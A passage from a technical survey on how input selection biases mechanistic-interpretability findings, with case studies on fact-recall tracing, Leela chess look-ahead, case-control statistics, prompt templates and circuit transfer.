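| Guesswork | answers about obscure subjects that appear for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia | 3,282 |
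| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences with no fact to complete | "Nara also enjoyed success in": the | 1,000 |

Causal tracing gave a different result for each scenario. Only exact recall had the clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject. For guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the last word of the prompt mattered most, and for heuristics no single position stood out. Results for two larger models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, support the same conclusions. This fits Meng and colleagues' interpretation, because the pattern they attributed to memory is clearest where the model is most likely to be using memory.

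The researchers then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork prompts. The average for the mixture still peaked in the middle MLP layers, although two thirds of the prompts came from scenarios without that peak. Someone who saw only the average could easily assume that the model handles all 1,000 prompts this way. Rai and colleagues found a similar problem in circuit discovery, which can merge two distinct mechanisms into one circuit.

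A mixture can look like exact recall partly because noise can lower the probability of a confident answer by more. Suppose noise lowers a recalled answer from 80% to 10%, and restoring one state raises it to 45%. A guess falls from 6% to 2% and rises to 3%. The recalled answer adds 35 points to the total effect and the guess adds 1, so the average mostly reflects recall. Saynova and colleagues instead divided each gain by the probability that the noise had removed, which gives 50% for the recalled answer and 25% for the guess. This weakened the peak in the mixture but didn't remove it.

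Blocking attention also had different effects in each scenario. The table gives the largest drop in the answer's probability.

| Prompts for GPT-2 XL | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, right answers (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

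The original 60% is halfway between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, and Saynova and colleagues suspect that it averages over the two. The row for heuristics also averages opposite effects. Blocking the subject made the answer more likely when the wording of the prompt had suggested it, and slightly less likely when the name had suggested it.

PRISM also filters its prompts strictly, and its scenarios differ in more than the mechanism. Every exact-recall answer is correct and concerns a well-known subject, while every heuristic answer concerns an invented one. The heuristic prompts therefore show what GPT-2 XL does with a name it has never seen. PRISM leaves out cases where a real person's name also suggests the right country, in which the model may use memory, the name or both. A small neural network identified the scenario from the tracing results for 73% to 78% of prompts, compared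 with 25% for guessing, but it may have relied partly on differences other than the mechanism.

The exact-recall set also covers only 191 facts, so each fact appears about seven times, in different words, among its 1,322 prompts. The main tracing results use the prompts with the most probable answers in each scenario. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the least probable answers, the last word of the prompt mattered more. They suggest that their test of confidence may need improvement, or that models may behave differently when an answer is improbable.

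Some heuristics escaped the filters. For 1,771 prompts about invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave a stable answer even though Saynova and colleagues had detected no heuristic. For example, it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers excluded these prompts, but similar cues may affect answers about real people in the exact-recall set. They designed PRISM to produce clean examples, not to classify every prompt, so the sizes of the four sets don't show how often a model recalls facts and how often it guesses.

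Sorting the prompts doesn't settle where other models store facts, either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the last word of the subject.

### Puzzles that Leela solves and then loses

PRISM can separate the mechanisms behind right answers, but finding out why a model fails requires inputs on which it fails. Sandmann and colleagues studied such inputs in Leela with an adapted logit lens, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. On some of the puzzles it failed, the network would have chosen the right move if it had stopped at an earlier layer. They call these forgotten puzzles.

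A later study applied the original look-ahead study's filtering criteria to the full puzzle database. This yielded 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not at the final layer. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

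An earlier layer might have picked the right move by luck. There are 15 points at which to read out a move before the final layer, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a lucky hit, at least one would succeed in 54% of puzzles. (The real chance is lower, because neighbouring layers tend to agree.) The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the target square of the third move had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, as it did in solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test this way.
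- A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.
- In the attention head L12H12, removing the single weight that links the target squares of the third and first moves had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of puzzles.

They also tested whether the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Removing the single weight in L12H12 displaced the correct move in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the other weights in the head. Removing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other paths.

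Look-ahead was working, so something else must have overridden it. In the general set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. In 68.3% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers measured which kinds of move each layer favours using hand-written scoring terms from an old version of the Stockfish chess engine. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers gave increasing weight to the player's own safety.

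To test whether this preference was the cause, the researchers added a fixed vector to the activations in the second-to-last layer, which made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose the strength of this steering on the general set, then removed the 53 filtered forgotten puzzles that also appeared in that set. With steering, Leela solved 71.7% of the remaining forgotten puzzles. On the general set, this kind of steering improved the results much more than adding random vectors did.

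**Solved puzzles could not reveal the override.** If a late layer replaces the right move with a wrong one, Leela fails the puzzle and the success filter removes it. In the puzzles that remain, disabling the late layer can leave the right move in place or spoil it, but it can't repair a wrong one, so the layer can only look harmless or helpful. With Leela's search switched on, Sandmann and colleagues found that reading the moves from the second-to-last layer instead of the last one gave worse results on solved puzzles and better results on forgotten ones.

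A study of only solved puzzles could have found hints of the override, such as a late layer that lowers the probability of the right move while leaving it as Leela's top choice. But it would have had no evidence that the override ever makes Leela get a puzzle wrong. It could also have given the impression that look-ahead always leads to the right move, since Leela looks ahead and finds the right move in every puzzle in the set.

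Selecting failures creates the opposite bias. The last layer always looks harmful in forgotten puzzles, because they are defined as puzzles that an earlier layer gets right and the last layer gets wrong. But in a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated about 600 points above the version without the last layer, so the last layer improves Leela's play considerably in most positions.

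The 71.7% figure comes from the forgotten puzzles, all of which Leela had failed, so steering could only raise the score. On the general set, the same steering solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 that Leela had solved before, which is still a clear gain. However, puzzles reward bold moves, and the losses could be larger in ordinary positions, where caution is usually right. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it must do more than reveal solutions a layer had already found.

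Forgotten puzzles are also a minority of Leela's failures. Steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set. Combined with the other figures, this implies that about 450 of Leela's roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles and about 690 were puzzles that no layer had solved. The finding that look-ahead works normally applies only to the 450. Look-ahead may well break down in many of the 690, but the researchers' selection rule excluded such puzzles from the look-ahead experiments.

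### Sampling successes and failures separately

The case-control study is a standard way for epidemiologists to study an outcome without following a whole population. They choose people with a disease (the cases) and people without it (the controls), then compare how many in each group had some exposure, such as smoking. An interpretability researcher can treat the model's failures as cases and its successes as controls. The exposure can be a feature of the input, or whether a given mechanism is active.

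The sacrifices in Leela's puzzles illustrate what this design can estimate. The table uses the approximate number of forgotten puzzles in the general set and omits puzzles that no layer solved. The last row is a random sample of the solved puzzles, the same size as the forgotten group.

| Puzzles | Sacrifice | No sacrifice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 256 | 194 | 450 |
| Solved, all | 2,304 | 6,556 | 8,860 |
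| Solved, sampled | 117 | 333 | 450 |

With all the solved puzzles, the odds ratio between sacrifices and forgetting is (256 × 6,556) / (194 × 2,304), or about 3.8. With the sample, it is (256 × 333) / (194 × 117), also about 3.8. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023) give the general argument in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*. Let a and b be the numbers of exposed and unexposed cases, and c and d the numbers of exposed and unexposed people without the disease. The population odds ratio is ad/bc. If researchers sample controls without regard to exposure and get e exposed and f unexposed, f/e estimates d/c, so af/be estimates ad/bc.

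Most other quantities do not survive:

| Quantity | All forgotten and solved puzzles | Equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Puzzles that are forgotten | 4.8% | 50% |
| Sacrifice puzzles that are forgotten | 10% | 69% |
| Other puzzles that are forgotten | 2.9% | 37% |
| Ratio of the two rates above | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Puzzles with a sacrifice | 27% | 41% |

The researcher chose the 50% figure, so it doesn't measure how often Leela forgets a solution. The same caution applies to Sandmann and colleagues' filtered sets, where 27% of the puzzles are forgotten, compared with about 5% in the general set.

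The odds ratio is guaranteed to stay the same only if, within each group, selection doesn't depend on the exposure. The filters from the look-ahead study don't meet this condition among forgotten puzzles. Of those that passed, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, compared with 57% in the general set, so the filters multiply the odds of a sacrifice by about five. Unless they do the same to solved puzzles, comparing the filtered sets would give the wrong odds ratio. Later exclusions can cause the same problem. For the patching experiment, Sandmann and colleagues could use 65% of the forgotten puzzles but only 51% of the solved ones.

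An odds ratio can differ greatly from the ratio of rates when the outcome is common. In an example from the paper *Case-Control Studies*, 40% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have a disease. Smokers are eight times as likely to have it, but the odds ratio is about 12.7. Language models fail often enough on many tasks for this difference to matter.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of rates directly by choosing the controls differently. As *Collapsibility in case-control studies* explains, the meaning of the odds ratio depends on how they choose them. If they draw the controls from all inputs, including failures, the comparison becomes

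(a/b) / [(a + c)/(b + d)] = [a/(a + c)] / [b/(b + d)],

which is the failure rate among exposed inputs divided by the rate among the rest. In the chess example, a random 450 of all 9,310 puzzles would include about 124 with a sacrifice and 326 without. The result is (256/194) / (124/326), or about 3.5, the correct ratio.

Estimating the rates themselves also requires the overall failure rate. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes how to reweight the cases so that the disease is as common in the sample as in the population. With 450 forgotten and 450 sampled solved puzzles, each forgotten puzzle gets a weight of 450/8,860, or about 0.051. The 256 forgotten sacrifices then count as 13, and combining them with the 117 solved ones gives the correct failure rate of 10%. Epidemiologists often have to take the overall rate from another source,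 but an interpretability researcher can usually measure it by running the model on a random sample before filtering.

The design can still distort the relation between two mechanisms that both affect success. Each group is selected on success, which is a collider, so correlations within it can be misleading. Pooling equal numbers from both groups doesn't restore the original correlation unless the researcher reweights them. An odds ratio also doesn't show that the exposure causes the failure. Sandmann and colleagues needed steering as well as the count of sacrifices to argue that a preference for safety was responsible.

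Including failures requires a measure that works when there is no right answer to restore. In the original chess study, a comparison board had to lower the probability of the correct move to below 10%, but in forgotten puzzles that probability is often already low. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the correct move's log odds to fall by at least 1. Researchers could use a similar measure to apply causal tracing to facts that a language model gets confidently wrong. If the middle MLP layers had the same peak for wrong answers, the peak would show that the model was retrieving information about the subject, but not that the information was true.

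## Requiring inputs to have a fixed structure

Success filters and weaker-model filters select inputs by how a model answers them. Researchers also select inputs by their form, for instance by using only sentences from one template or only sums with a single-token answer. These structural constraints affect the results even though they have no obvious connection to the mechanism under study, because a model may handle inputs of different forms with different mechanisms.

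### Common constraints and the reasons for them

| Constraint | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One template | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", with other nouns and years | each position has the same role in every prompt, so researchers can average effects by position |
| Equal length | both prompts in a pair have 12 tokens | every activation has a matching place in the other run |
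| Single-token answer | "10 + 50 =" | one score at one position covers the whole answer |
| One correct continuation | a list of permitted answers in the prompt | the model has no other reasonable way to continue |
| Forced reply | chess positions in which the opponent has one good reply | there is a single future move to look for |

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) includes an example of prompts that list the permitted answers. "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" are each followed by an instruction to respond with France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". Without the list, a model might continue both prompts with the same uninformative word. But the list also changes the task, since the model can choose a country from the prompt instead of producing one unaided.

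### Features that never vary

If a component responds only to something that an input and its comparison input share, its activations on the two are identical. Patching it therefore has zero measured effect, however much the model relies on it.

The formula for edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that many circuit studies use, makes this explicit. It estimates the effect of patching the connection from component u to component v as

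effect ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm,

where zᵤ is the output of u on the original input, z*ᵤ is its output on the comparison input, and ∇ᵥm is the sensitivity of the model's score m to the input of v. For a component that handles only shared features, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero even if the score is very sensitive to v.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) used patching to study how GPT-2 Small compares years. One pair of prompts was "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the same sentence with 1701 in place of 1741. GPT-2 computes each token's activations from that token and the ones before it, so the two runs have identical activations up to and including the first "17". Patching those activations from one run into the other changes nothing, so it can't reveal what the model does in that part of the prompt, including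 any processing that detects that a start year is coming.

Mean ablation also misses any component that has the same activation on every prompt in the dataset, because replacing that activation with its mean changes nothing. Setting the activation to zero, or to its mean over more varied text, would reveal the component.

Which features cancel depends on the comparison input. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" shows where the model represents the name it should give. One name still appears twice, so the effect of a component that only detects a repeated name cancels. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition, so that component can show an effect. Mueller and colleagues even say that the comparison input largely defines the task.

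Researchers cause this cancellation on purpose. If two prompts differed in landmark, language and length, a change in the output after patching could come from any of the three or a combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, therefore recommends a comparison input that removes the relevant information and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. Matched prompts also keep the patched activations realistic, because each is a value the component takes on an actual input. Jenner and colleagues point out that a very different chess board would change the activations of many components, so patching from it would reveal nothing specific about look-ahead.

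This argument supports matching the two inputs within a pair, but not using the same template for every pair. A researcher can compare the Colosseum with the Louvre in an English question, an Italian question and a long paragraph, and each comparison is still easy to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly recommend narrow variations for exploring a model and a wide distribution of prompts for confirming a circuit. A feature that is constant within every pair still cancels out, so finding the components that handle it requires some pairs that differ in that feature.

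Sometimes no single comparison is enough. In another experiment, Haklay and colleagues studied gender bias with sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", where Llama-3-8B often takes "she" to mean the nurse. Comparing this sentence with one that replaces "she" with "he" would have picked out a different part of the mechanism than comparing it with one that swaps the professions. They used mean ablation over all four combinations of pronoun and stereotype to recover more of the process the model uses to decide whom a pronoun refers to.

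### Narrower ranges weaken correlations

A feature that varies only a little doesn't cancel completely, but it correlates more weakly with other variables. Suppose an attention head's activity increases with the distance between a name and its repetition, with a correlation of 0.6 over ordinary text. A template allows only small differences in distance, so the correlation will be lower among prompts from the template.

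Psychologists call this range restriction, and they know it from admission tests. A university can compare test scores with later grades only for the students it admitted, whose scores are all fairly high. Let r be the correlation in the full population, and let u be the standard deviation of the selected variable in the restricted sample divided by its standard deviation in the population. The correlation in the restricted sample is then

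r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

To derive this, we scale both variables to have standard deviation 1 in the population. If the relation is linear, Y equals rX plus an error with variance 1 − r². Selecting on X changes neither the slope nor the error. In the selected sample, X has variance u², the covariance of X and Y is ru², and Y has variance r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

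If the template reduces the standard deviation of the distance to 40% of its usual value, then u = 0.4 and

r' = 0.6 × 0.4 / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.16) = 0.24 / 0.835 ≈ 0.29.

The distance now explains about 8% of the variance in the head's activity instead of 36%. With 40 prompts, a correlation of 0.29 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the researcher might conclude that distance doesn't affect the head. The slope is still the same, so each extra token of distance has as much effect on the head as before. Reporting the slope as well as the correlation would make this mistake less likely.

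The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives an example with real data. The correlation between scores on the SAT and the ACT, another American college admission test, is 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, u is 0.51 and the correlation is 0.43. The formula predicts 0.41, which is close, although real scores only roughly satisfy its assumptions of a linear relation and the same spread of errors at every value of X.

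Selection can also widen the range. If a researcher keeps only the extremes, such as very short and very long distances, u is greater than 1 and the correlation rises. The chapter's example drops everyone within half a standard deviation of the average, which gives u = 1.26 and would raise a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.69. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they keep only the clearest examples of two categories.

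Unlike the selection behind Berkson's paradox, selection on X alone can't create an association or reverse its sign, because r' always has the same sign as r and is zero when r is zero.

Structural constraints often act on a third variable rather than directly on either of the two being correlated. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, describe a second formula for selection on a variable Z that is correlated with X or Y. Prompt length could be such a variable. If the activity of each of two attention heads has a correlation of 0.7 with length, and the heads are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other over all prompts is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Among prompts of equal length it is zero. Fixing the length helps a researcher who wants to know whether one head influences the other, because length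 no longer links them, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the two heads tend to be active together in ordinary use.

### Constraints that make a target predictable

A constraint can also make a result look stronger. For example, a probe predicts Leela's third move with 92% accuracy, but Jenner and colleagues used a forced-reply rule that keeps only puzzles in which that move is predictable.

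The highest accuracy any probe could reach depends on how often the opponent's reply is forced. Suppose it is forced in half of all positions, and in the other half the opponent has two equally likely replies, each requiring a different third move. A network that looks ahead perfectly could then predict the third move every time in the forced positions and half the time in the others, or 75% overall. If a researcher kept only the forced positions, the same network could score 100% without being any better at looking ahead. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without an estimate of this maximum.

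The constraint may also make the target easier to guess without looking ahead. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the probe identified the third move's target square 15% of the time, whereas a random guess among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. A random network hasn't learned to look ahead, so the probe must have used regularities in the positions. Repeating this control on positions without a forced reply would show how much the constraint contributes. In experiments on language models, limiting the possible answers to five countries and "unknown" has a similar effect, because a random guess is right about one time in six.

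The forced-reply rule may also have affected a later result. Cruz trained probes on puzzles with five moves that all land on different squares, and found the fourth move, made by the opponent, harder to predict than the fifth, made by the player. Cruz suggests that Leela represents the opponent's moves less directly than its own. It's also possible that the opponent had several good options on the fourth move, since the rule required only the second move to be predictable.

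### One average over several kinds of puzzle

Inputs that meet the same structural constraints can still differ. The chess puzzles had all passed the same filters, but Cruz divided them further by which moves land on the same square. The first move's target square is labeled 1, and each new square gets the next number. In pattern 112, the first two moves land on the same square, as when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved, and the third lands elsewhere. Cruz then patched one attention head at a time in the three-move puzzles.

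| Pattern | Target squares | Heads with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | all three moves share a square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 112 | the first two share a square | L12H12 |
| 122 | the last two share a square | none stands out |
| 123 | all three are different | none stands out |

In pattern 112, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in any of the four patterns. The head matters less in the other patterns, so it can't be the general route for information about future moves to reach the first move. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are unclear, because removing their attention weights between the relevant squares had little effect.

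Within pattern 112, head L12H12 is especially important when the third move is checkmate. In some longer puzzles, another head, L12H17, seems to have a similar function, mainly when the sequence doesn't end in checkmate.

The longer puzzles suggest that these differences are systematic. Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect in pattern 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and a weak one in 11233. The third move follows the same order, with the strongest effect in 112, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122. So the effect of a future move seems to depend on how its square relates to the squares of the two moves before it. Averaging over all the puzzles would hide this regularity.

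When different puzzles use different mechanisms, averaging over them can make it look as if there is only one. Suppose that head G matters only in puzzles where the first two moves share a square, and head H only in the others. Patching either head where it matters lowers the log odds by 0.7. If 83% of the puzzles have a shared square, as in the chess study's selected set, the average effects are 0.58 for G and 0.12 for H. A researcher would probably describe G as the mechanism and H as a minor contributor. In the original puzzles, 47% have a shared square, so the averages would be 0.33 and 0.37, and H would seem slightly more important. Neither pair of averages would show that no puzzle uses both heads.

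Rai and colleagues deliberately produced such a mixture by combining equal numbers of sums and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found from the combined dataset had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the circuits found from each task alone. But 15% of its connections appeared only in the circuit for sums, 55% only in the circuit for boxes, and 28% in both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. Researchers then don't need to guess the relevant patterns in advance.

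Dividing the data by hand leaves fewer usable inputs as the constraints add up. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz needed puzzles with two plausible first moves, each followed by a predictable reply and a predictable third move. The squares also had to differ, the puzzle had to be hard for the weaker network, and the solution could not end in checkmate. Of about 4.06 million puzzles, 609 met these conditions, or about one in 6,700. Patching the alternative line's third-move square often made Leela more likely to choose the main first move, which is good evidence that it can consider two lines. The results for individual patterns come from as few as 36 puzzles, and they provide very little evidence of how often Leela does this.

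### Circuit discovery with prompts of different lengths

Automatic circuit discovery methods often avoid the equal-length requirement by adding up each connection's scores over all token positions. Haklay and colleagues identify two problems with this. If a connection scores +5 at one position and −5 at another, the total is zero and the method discards it, although it matters at both positions. A connection that scores 0.5 at each of ten positions totals 5, so it ranks above one that scores 3 at a single position and zero elsewhere.

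They measured both problems in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they prevented scores from cancelling across positions, 17.1% of the connections in the top 1% changed. When they ranked connections by the largest score at any position instead of the total, 17.5% of them changed. Switching to a different sample of the data changed only about 4%.

Their method scores each connection separately at each position, including connections that carry information from one token to another. To combine prompts of different lengths, they divide every prompt into labelled spans, a plan they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, even though the second takes up more tokens. The method then works as follows:

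1. It scores the connections between individual tokens in each prompt.
2. It adds up the scores of all connections that run from a token in one span to a token in another (or within the same span).
3. It averages these sums over the prompts and builds a circuit from the highest-ranking connections.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, it converts the connections between spans back into connections between tokens.

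Haklay and colleagues tested the method on year comparisons, the sentences about two names, and the sentences about gender bias. It reached high faithfulness with much smaller circuits than those found by the method that ignores position, and the difference was orders of magnitude on the year comparisons. Adding up scores over positions had therefore brought in many connections that the model uses at only a few positions.

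A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schemas and apply them. Its schemas worked about as well as those written by people when it was also given the tokens that most influenced the studied model. Without them, it put all four digits of the start year into one span. The human schema separated the first two digits from the last two and produced more faithful small circuits. So even a flexible structure includes assumptions about which parts of a prompt the model treats as units.

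The method doesn't require spans to have equal length, but they must come in the same order. Sentences that name the recipient first ("When Mary and John") therefore needed a separate dataset from sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary"). A schema could put both names into one span, but this would mix their effects. The researchers also dropped up to 10% of the prompts in a dataset because the language model couldn't validly apply the schema to them. The prompts came from templates, 15 for the sentences about two names and 33 for those about gender bias, so the results don't show how well schemas would work on ordinary text.

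### Numbers that fit in one token

The effect of a constraint can depend heavily on the model, as the year-comparison task shows. Haklay and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gave a valid answer to every prompt they tested, while Llama-3-8B gave no valid answers. Llama splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, but the prompts end with the two-digit token "17". Such a token presumably seldom came before another two digits in Llama's training data, and the model predicts blank space instead. Its score of 0% therefore doesn't show that it can't compare years.

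Studies of arithmetic usually restrict both the numbers and the answer to single tokens. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used three-digit numbers, which Llama 3 treats as single tokens. They found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. For example, when the model was adding 347 and 231, replacing the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 could change the answer from 578 to 573, which has the units digit of the other sum, 773. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced the expected answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

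The main experiments also excluded carries. Of all pairs of three-digit numbers whose sum has three digits, only about a third (108,900 of 320,400) can be added without a carry. In these sums, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in the same position, so a method that handled each position separately would always be right. Neither of the two sums being compared has a carry, so any component that responds only to carries has the same activation in both runs and cancels out.

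Baeumel and colleagues recognised this limitation and tested carries separately, on 200 examples for each position. They replaced the activations of the units neurons in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1 into the tens. If these neurons also transmitted the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more. The carry probably depends on other components, which the study didn't identify. This follow-up is a good model for other studies because the researchers varied the feature they had previously held constant.

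They also studied Gemma 2 9B, which treats every digit as a separate token, so it produces only the "5" of 578 in its first step. At that step they found no neurons for the units. The neurons for the hundreds made up 70% to 90% of each layer they examined, and a group for the tens was large in only a few layers. They conclude that Gemma computes the next digit and perhaps checks for a carry from the one after it. Since Gemma also solves over 98% of the sums, the parallel groups in Llama 3 are not the only way to add accurately.

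The same difference could arise within Llama 3 when the numbers get longer. If it splits other four-digit numbers as it splits years, it has to write the answer to 1,234 + 5,678 as "691" and then "2". To get "691" right, it must already have accounted for the carry from 4 + 8, even though it hasn't yet written the last digit. Sums like this would test both the single-token constraint and the exclusion of carries.

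## Whether findings hold on inputs outside the selected set

Researchers can check a finding by repeating the experiment on inputs that their selection rule left out, such as addition problems that require carrying. Several groups have recently done this for circuits and got conflicting results, which are hard to interpret because a circuit found on new inputs can look different even when the model uses the same mechanism.

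### A neuron with three apparent meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to list the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this with sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. The top question-answering passages began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, a character took a document, a card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and mistaken it for a general account of the neuron.

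Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top-ranked and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four sources. Random directions, which combine BERT's neurons in arbitrary proportions, showed patterns about as often as single neurons (82%).

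Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from the four sources occupy separate regions of its activation space, and within each region, sentences on similar topics are close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic, even if the direction encodes nothing.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. In the novels, 27% of word–neuron pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages, though this is about twice the rate expected by chance.

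*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing on several datasets, which reduces the risk of an illusion but does not remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes neurons that promote one particular next word, using prompts from The Pile, a large collection of text datasets. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of these datasets. The researchers acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text. They also left weaker activations to future work, so their interpretations cover only each neuron's strongest activations.

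### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

Circuits have firmer support than lists of examples because researchers find them by intervention, but the evidence still comes from selected inputs. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four standard tasks, keeping the rule for the right answer but changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. For the sentences about Mary and John, they added a third person, used the passive voice, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

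They found a circuit for each version from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from comparable versions. For a circuit found on version i and tested on version j, they calculated

shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ),

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on test prompts D. This compares the imported circuit with the one that version j produces itself. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts. The table adds up the results for three language models.

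| Task | Pairs of versions | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient (Mary and John) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 32% of the pairs transferred both ways, but three quarters of the pairs came from the box task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 (43%) transferred both ways.

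Some failures were large. In one set of prompts, the model reads a list of eight objects in boxes and recalls one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found from questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who asked only about the first object would have missed this drop, even when testing on held-out prompts.

One-way transfer can occur when one version of a task requires everything the other does and more. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found from sums of three numbers also covered sums of two, but one found from sums of two did not cover sums of three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because neither circuit explains what the model does on the other version.

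Adding more varied inputs does not solve the problem if researchers still look for a single circuit. That circuit can combine separate mechanisms and still be faithful on all the inputs, as happened with the mixture of sums and questions about boxes. Across all the pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues mixed, 88% to 99% of the combined circuit's connections also appeared in the circuits for the separate tasks. To detect that a circuit combines mechanisms, researchers have to find a circuit for each kind of input separately and then test it on the others.

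Rai and colleagues also tested their proposal to group prompts by which connections matter. On the seven pairs that failed both ways, the groups largely matched the versions. For four of these pairs, the circuits found from the groups clearly divided the versions between them. Random groups divided the versions for two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so for now it detects only the clearest differences.

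Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper split when they looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to choose a singular or plural verb to match a subject, as in "The book on the table". The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

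Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. They also tested models that OpenAI researchers had trained so that most weights were zero, in the hope that these would use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore come from the models reusing the same few parts for separate algorithms.

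Most of this evidence is about which connections the circuits contain, not whether one template's circuit works on another. In the one functional failure the paper reports, the researchers patched a circuit from one prompt into another. This should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Transfer can therefore fail, but one case is not enough to estimate how often.

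### Different circuits for the same computation

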